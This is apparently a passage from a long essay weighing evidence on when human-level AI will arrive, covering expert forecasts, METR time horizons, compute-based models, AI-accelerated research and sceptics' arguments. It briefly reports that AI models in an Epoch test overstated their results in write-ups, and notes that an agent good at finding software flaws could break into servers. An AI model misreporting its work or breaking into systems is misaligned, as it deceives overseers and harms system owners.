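Yudkowsky expects no alarm to signal that AGI is near, because people can always dispute what a sign means. When a computer beat the world chess champion, researchers learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than many had thought. Prominent sceptics had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI impressed them with its intelligence in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would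 be met only when AGI had practically arrived.

Fission supports part of this. A strong sign appeared almost four years before the pile, and many physicists understood it immediately. John Dunning's group at Columbia detected the energy of fission on the night of January 25, 1939, and he wrote in his notebook that night, "Here is real atomic energy!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, according to his colleague Luis Alvarez. After he saw the signals on a screen, he worked out within minutes that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Newspapers covered the discovery within days.

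But the physicists couldn't convince others that it was urgent. When Szilard and his colleagues met government officials that October, the Army's representative told them it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. So the history of fission fits the claim that no sign will settle the argument, but it counts against the essay's stronger claim that people usually have no idea what is coming even three months ahead.

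AI's history since 2017 also gives mixed support to Yudkowsky's predictions. He expected it to become socially acceptable for researchers to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were publicly predicting it in much less than ten years, so either AGI is now very close or he overestimated how long embarrassment would keep people quiet. He was right that the disagreement would continue, since informed groups still give median dates as far apart as 2032 and 2050.

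### What an expert's "far" is worth

The argument depends on how much an expert's opinion should change someone else's. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is near, say within ten years, and then hears an expert say it is far. Suppose also that the expert would say "far" with probability 0.9 if it were far and 0.7 if it were near.

In 100 such situations, AI would be near in 30, and the expert would say "far" in 21 of those. AI would be far in the other 70, and the expert would say so in 63. The listener would therefore hear "far" 84 times, and AI would be near in 21 of those, or 25%. Hearing "far" would lower the listener's estimate only from 30% to 25%.

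An expert who could reliably tell whether AI was near or far would provide much stronger evidence. If the probability of saying "far" fell to 0.1 when AI was near, the listener would hear "far" 66 times, and AI would be near in only 3 of those cases, or about 5%. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the *likelihood ratio*. When the two are almost equal, the statement provides almost no evidence, however eminent the speaker is.

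The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of evidence. All the probabilities are made up.

| What the listener learns | Probability if AI is near | Probability if AI is far | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious expert says "far" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |
| An expert who can tell says "far" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| The cautious expert says "soon" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% |
| An executive who nearly always says "soon" says it again | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
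| Nobody knows a method yet | 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% |

If "far" is weak evidence because cautious experts nearly always say it, then "soon" from one of them is strong evidence. But "soon" is also weak evidence when it comes from someone who would say it anyway. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore gives as much reason to doubt confident early dates as confident late ones. He accepts this, and says nobody can reliably forecast such events more than a year or two ahead.

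The last row is a reply to people who conclude too much from the historical cases. Some inventions arrive soon after experts say they can't see how to make them, but many problems that nobody knows how to solve stay unsolved for a long time. The lack of a known method is a reason to think early success is less likely, but not to rule it out.

Agreement among experts adds less evidence than it seems to when they all rely on the same facts. If ten experts like the cautious one judged independently and all said "far", the 30% would fall to about 3%. After Rutherford's speech, the Associated Press found three American scientists who agreed with him, including Rabi. They accepted the technical limits he had cited, so their agreement added little to his statement. An expert who explains why a particular route is blocked gives listeners something they can check, so detailed arguments for a long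 wait deserve separate treatment.

### Cases chosen for their surprise

The stories of Wilbur Wright and Fermi show that experts sometimes say success is far off when it is near. They don't show how often this happens, or what experts say when success really is far off. We would need to know both to judge how much weight to give an expert who says "it is decades away."

People rarely tell stories about experts who said "decades" and were right. Suppose experts said 100 technologies were decades away, and they were right about 95, but the other five arrived within five years. Someone who collected only the embarrassing quotations would have five good stories, even though the experts were usually right.

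Fusion power is a counterexample. In 1922 the British chemist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. There is still no commercial fusion power station, so anyone who said it would take much longer was right. Flying cars are a different kind of counterexample. Engineers flew working versions in the 1940s, but hardly anyone bought one, so people who expected one in every garage were wrong, even though the machine was feasible.

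Forecasts about atomic energy were themselves more varied than the usual quotations suggest. Most of the examples below come from Badash and colleagues.

| Date | Who | View of atomic energy | Time until the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Certain to come, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century | 20 years |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come after travel to the moon | 18 years |
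| September 1933 | Rutherford | "Moonshine", at least by known methods | 9 years |
| December 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Researchers will learn to set off explosive chain reactions | 7 years |
| January 1936 | Bohr | The goal seems "remoter" as knowledge advances | 7 years |
| December 1938 | Szilard | Can't make a chain reaction work | 4 years |
| February 1939 | Fermi | 10% chance of a chain reaction | Under 4 years |

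Joliot-Curie and Bohr, both Nobel laureates, spoke within about two months of each other and gave opposite impressions. The experts of the 1930s look blind or prophetic depending on whether one quotes only Bohr or only Joliot-Curie. Many other people expected too much too early. In 1900, for example, the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps.

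Vernadsky's forecast has aged best, because he was sure of the outcome and admitted that he didn't know the date.

### When a good forecast looks foolish

A forecast can look absurd in hindsight without having been a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a fair 20-sided die once a year until it shows a 1. The average wait is 20 years, no matter how many rolls have already failed. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore still say "20 years on average" just before the roll that succeeds.

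The same forecaster would also give a 5% chance of a 1 on the next roll and about a 23% chance of one within five rolls. A bad forecaster hears "20 years on average" and concludes that nothing will happen in the next five years.

The same reasoning makes Wilbur's remark less embarrassing. If he meant an average wait of fifty years with the same chance every year, he was giving flight about a 4% chance within two years. If 25 inventors each gave their own project that chance and all judged well, about one should succeed in time, and people will quote that one. Fermi's ten per cent is even easier to defend, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single case is not enough to judge either man's forecasting ability.

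Real technologies differ from dice because evidence can arrive before success does. Anyone who still gave a chain reaction the same odds after the neutron experiments of March 1939 as in 1936 was making a mistake. Fermi had already changed his mind. AI researchers may get more such evidence than the physicists did. Before fission was discovered, physicists had no partly working chain reaction to measure, but an AI system can do part of what people do, and researchers can measure how that part grows.

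## What measured trends and forecasting models say about the date

The best-known measure of how much human work AI can do is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When METR introduced it in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours. Forecasters use models to turn trends like this one into dates, which depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

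### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

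Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. For example, a hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon and b = 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would therefore be one hour.

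A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can differ by more than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

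### From 30 seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

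The figures for GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At face value, the last two rows show little more than one doubling in nine months, but the two measurements used different sets of tasks.

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in the first part of 2025. Early the next year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores the results, and couldn't keep that up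 once it took a sizable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months.

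An agent that reached a one-month horizon on that date would still fail at half of the month-long tasks, so the date is not a forecast of human-level AI. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a program can check, so they leave out most of what people do for a living. METR rejects the idea that its chart means AI may soon replace a large part of all office work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often suggest this. The professionals METR hires start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is comparable to two hours' work by a new employee, and someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

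OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on real work, less than a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours.

The gap is even wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. The next table repeats the extrapolation to a 167-hour month from three starting points. For the second starting point, the horizon at 80% success is again assumed to be a fifth of the horizon at 50%.

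| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 27 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: about 5.4 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Real work at OpenAI, 80% success: 16 minutes | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |

Even the slowest of these paths reaches a one-month horizon in 2032. Exponential growth takes only a few years to make up for a starting point a hundred times lower, so the wait may not be long even if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do now.

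Naam makes a better argument for a long wait, which is that horizons on real work are growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October, so the horizon at that lower success rate at least doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving quickly at completing long tasks some of the time and more slowly at completing short ones reliably, which would explain both findings. But OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which would distort both comparisons.

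### When the tests run out

METR has trouble measuring the best models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. If a model completes nearly every task in such a set, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 15 hours or 60.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. The measurement's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. November's figure of 27 hours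 is close to her original forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so nobody can tell whether that forecast was right.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* points out that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Benchmark questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may score well from memory. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented such leaks in widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Leaks make progress seem faster than it is, while saturation makes it seem to stop when it hasn't.

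### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to deal with saturation is to combine many tests, so that harder ones can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the increase has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

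Naam cites a rule of thumb that a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's 3.6. This is some evidence that METR's trend isn't just a product of the tasks it uses.

Measured trends are weaker evidence about progress on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, which focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by marking answers automatically. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which models had no outside tools, but there was too little older data to be sure.

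An index also doesn't measure ability in a natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may be a huge increase in usefulness, or the reverse. A straight line on a chart of index scores is therefore a weak reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow in equal steps. Time horizons are better in this respect because they are measured in hours of human work, which have meaning outside the test.

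### Biological anchors

Before anyone had measured time horizons, the most influential forecasting model was based on the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The first part of the model is a forecast of how much computing a company could afford in each future year, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient training methods. The second is a guess at how much computing the training would need. Nobody knew that amount, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One, at the low end, was a human upbringing. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total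 is 10^24 operations. Another, at the high end, was all the computation done by the nervous systems of every animal in the evolutionary history that led to humans, which she put at about 10^41 operations. The remaining anchors mostly fell in between. She weighted the anchors, and the combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

The forecast date depends most on the estimate of how much computation training will need. Suppose that the amount developers can afford, adjusted for better methods, doubles every year. If training needs 1,000 times as much as expected, success comes about ten years later, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings, so choosing the highest instead of the lowest makes the date about 56 years later.

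In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, not counting improvements in methods. At that pace it would grow 1,000-fold in less than five years. But much of the growth comes from bigger budgets, which can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

Leading models passed the upbringing anchor of 10^24 operations by 2023 without becoming transformative. This is not very surprising, because Cotra had given that anchor little weight and assumed that machines would learn less efficiently than brains.

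In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold. She now thought an AI that could automate AI research would be enough, because it could then help to develop everything else. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models based on computing now generally fall in the 2030s, and recommend that independent researchers test the models' assumptions much more rigorously than anyone has so far.

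### The AI Futures Project's model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. The project has since moved its forecasts later and then earlier.

Its model includes the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, which Cotra's original report largely left out. The project forecasts three milestones along the way:

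- *Automated Coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

During 2025, forecasts shifted to later dates. In December the project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with a new one, which put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old model had. The date moved mainly because the researchers now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

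AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon that an Automated Coder would need at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

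Changing the required horizon and the doubling time can shorten the wait by about two years. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour. If the required horizon is three years of work, or about 6,000 hours, reaching it takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. If it is one year of work, reaching it takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. New measurements supported the faster doubling time. The required horizon is much closer to guesswork, because nobody has yet seen an AI replace a whole engineering department. By August the project had given most weight to a different input, how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it was so unclear what horizon would be enough.

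The project also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it somewhat.

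The forecasts changed most on November 10. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main cause of the change was a METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

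### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic invited METR to check the company's claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. They relied mainly on the company's capability index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the pace had doubled, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

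Outsiders can't check that 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation anyway. Infobae adds two weaknesses that METR acknowledges: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. Naam suggests that part of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That finding is hard to reconcile with METR's view, and readers would need the removed evidence to decide between the two.

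OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution. If AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's internal index should be rising much faster than Epoch AI's longer-run trend. It is rising only about 17% faster (16.4 points a year against 14), although the two indexes aren't identical.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Among the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months away. When they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2 times, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

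The February date deserves little trust. It comes from a small and extreme part of the model's original range, and it depends on a single estimate that METR itself considers very uncertain. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the date comes from the wrong part of that range. Lifland and colleagues don't rely on the date alone, and they call their analysis of why the model went wrong highly preliminary. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should get shorter, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, because small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate urgently needs more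 and better evidence.

### Direct tests of AI as a researcher

Researchers can also test AI on a research problem, as Epoch AI did in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already learned about the method in training, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

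In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human researchers rejected both resulting papers.

In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, where the goal is to make a program score as well as possible. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

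These results conflict less than they seem to, because models do very well when someone has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or whether a result is any good. OpenAI's records show a similar split. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones.

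These results come from a very small sample, two research questions and one invented method, and neither test used December's best models. The results are still a serious problem for a forecast of fully automated research in 2027, which requires AI to get good at choosing problems and judging results within about a year. METR's estimate is less affected, because faster coding and experiments can speed up research considerably while people keep choosing the direction.

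How much AI speeds up research matters most for long forecasts. Suppose human-level AI needs another 20 years of progress at the 2024 pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the wait is ten years. If it keeps doubling every two years, the wait is a little over four. But if the speed-up applies only to work that a program can check, and human-level AI also depends on other work, the wait could still be close to 20 years. All three cases fit METR's measurements so far, so people who forecast decades need reasons to think that the harder-to-check work will stay slow.

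## Reasoned arguments that human-level AI is still far off

Some people expect a long wait, for different reasons. Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy think current models lack abilities that people have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economy will absorb AI slowly, however good it gets. Ege Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development for long. These arguments concern different milestones, so evidence against one may not affect the others.

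### What language models lack

LeCun thinks nobody will reach human-level AI just by making language models larger. These models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. LeCun wants machines to have a *world model*, which predicts what would happen if the machine took a given action, so that the machine could plan by comparing predicted outcomes. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on this.

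He has also argued that errors build up in long answers. If each word has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 words.

The formula is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes no longer holds. Current models often notice a mistake and backtrack. If they couldn't, OpenAI's agents could hardly have worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and ended with a proof that passed a computer check.

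Most of LeCun's specific predictions have done badly. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In March 2025 he said that bigger language models would have enormous memories but could not invent solutions to new problems. In 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

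His defenders can reply that the systems of 2026 are more than enlarged text predictors, because they are also trained with automatic scoring and use proof checkers. That defends his claim about size alone but makes it much less useful for forecasting, since companies were always free to add such methods. His emphasis on the physical world looks stronger, because robots still lag far behind.

In October 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer, though people often cite him as an expert who thinks it is decades away.

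Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, gave a similar date for different reasons. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He had in mind an agent that a company could employ like a member of staff, and he said current agents could not learn from their work as an employee does. He also expected reliability to improve slowly, because at Tesla each additional "nine" (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) had taken about as much work as the last. If each nine takes two years, going from 90% to 99.99% takes six.

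Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy had dismissed AI's output as slop in October, but in December compared the new coding agents to a "powerful alien tool" and described an earthquake in his profession. He evidently had not foreseen this change, though it came within two months and in the field he knew best.

That doesn't refute his argument about reliability. OpenAI's records from 2026 fit the argument fairly well, since the company's agents sometimes complete long tasks but still fail at many short ones. Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

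### Multiplying ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, broke the problem into steps and reached a far more confident conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges gave AGI roughly a 10% to 45% chance by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and large-scale deployment, and set the human cost at $25 an hour.

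Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
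| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure, 16%, depends heavily on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100 times in 15 years, leaving a gap of about 1,000 times that closes only if AI needs much less computing than a brain. They think it might, and allow for a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

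Cotra's report on biological anchors used a figure for the brain of about 10^15 operations a second, at least 100,000 times lower. With that figure, the cost gap would already have closed. If the chance for this step were 80%, the final probability would be 2%.

All the probabilities are for 2043, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 could refute them. The first step looks more likely than it did in 2023, but treating both software steps as certain raises the overall estimate only to 1.7%. Treating the cost step as certain too raises it to about 10%. A reader who has seen AI excel at mathematics can still accept most of the argument, because much of it is about robots, factories and politics.

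Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of "less than 1%" has little bearing on when AI might become dangerous. They say that superhuman AGI could exist by 2043 and still miss their target because it was too expensive. They give a 60% chance that someone will have invented the necessary algorithms by then. Anyone who cites the "less than 1%" as a reason not to hurry with safety research should also cite the 60%.

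### Why the product comes out so low

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". If ten steps each have a 60% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 0.6%. At 80% each it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Someone slightly too pessimistic about every step can therefore become nearly certain that the outcome won't happen, even though each estimate looks reasonable.

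The usual objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI progress is generally easy and each of ten steps has a 90% chance. In the other, progress is hard and each has a 30% chance. Someone who looks at any one step will correctly give it 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the chance of all ten is 35% in the easy world and almost zero in the hard one, so the true answer is about 17%, nearly 30 times higher.

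Using 60% for the later steps is a mistake. If nine steps have already succeeded, the world is almost certainly the easy kind, and the tenth step has a 90% chance. Forecasters who mean to give such conditional probabilities can easily give their general impression of how hard a step is instead.

Critics also object that lists of steps leave out alternative routes. For example, an expensive AGI might discover how to run itself more cheaply. If two independent routes each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

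Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They say their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that their probabilities are properly conditional. They assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but would also be *more* likely to see war and heavy regulation, because governments would have more reason to react. That is a fair point, since correlation between the steps can lower their combined probability as well as raise it. They doubt that AI will speed up hardware progress much, partly because chips are approaching physical limits. Those limits don't rule out more efficient algorithms, though, and the wide range Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for AI's computing needs shows how little anyone knows about those needs.

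People who multiply the probabilities of the premises in the case that AI is dangerous can underestimate the danger in the same way, so multiplication isn't biased toward long timelines in particular.

### Electricity and the slow economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, is mainly about economic change. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, restated the argument in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. Although he and Kapoor call AI "normal", they expect it to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution.

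They divide the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and organisations restructure themselves around them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

His main example is electricity. Factories used to have one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric machine and gained little. The big gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws.

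So far the argument has held up well outside software. The Mayo Clinic, for example, has been adding radiologists. In software, AI writes most of the code at leading companies, so adoption has been much faster than the electricity example would suggest. Narayanan can call this an early stage, because software companies still have roughly their old form. But if such a large change isn't evidence that restructuring is going faster than he expects, it is hard to know what would be.

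The slow adoption of electric motors may be a poor guide for AI. An AI that matched good managers and engineers could help with its own adoption, including by redesigning factories, which motors could not do. Laws and customers' habits would still take time to change.

The 2025 essay also argues that intelligence can achieve only so much, because many outcomes depend on luck, missing information or other people's consent, and more thinking doesn't remove those obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Mathematics now seems to be one, and finding flaws in software may be another. The second is more troubling for control, because an agent with that skill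 could break into servers even if it were no better than people at forecasting.

Narayanan also says that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a company building a superhuman system in 2028, and it gives little reason to think that the company could control the system.

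### Erdil and the strength of the feedback loop

Erdil's forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an early debate between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI. Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Their disagreement was mostly about whether agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world, is a much harder problem than specialised skills.

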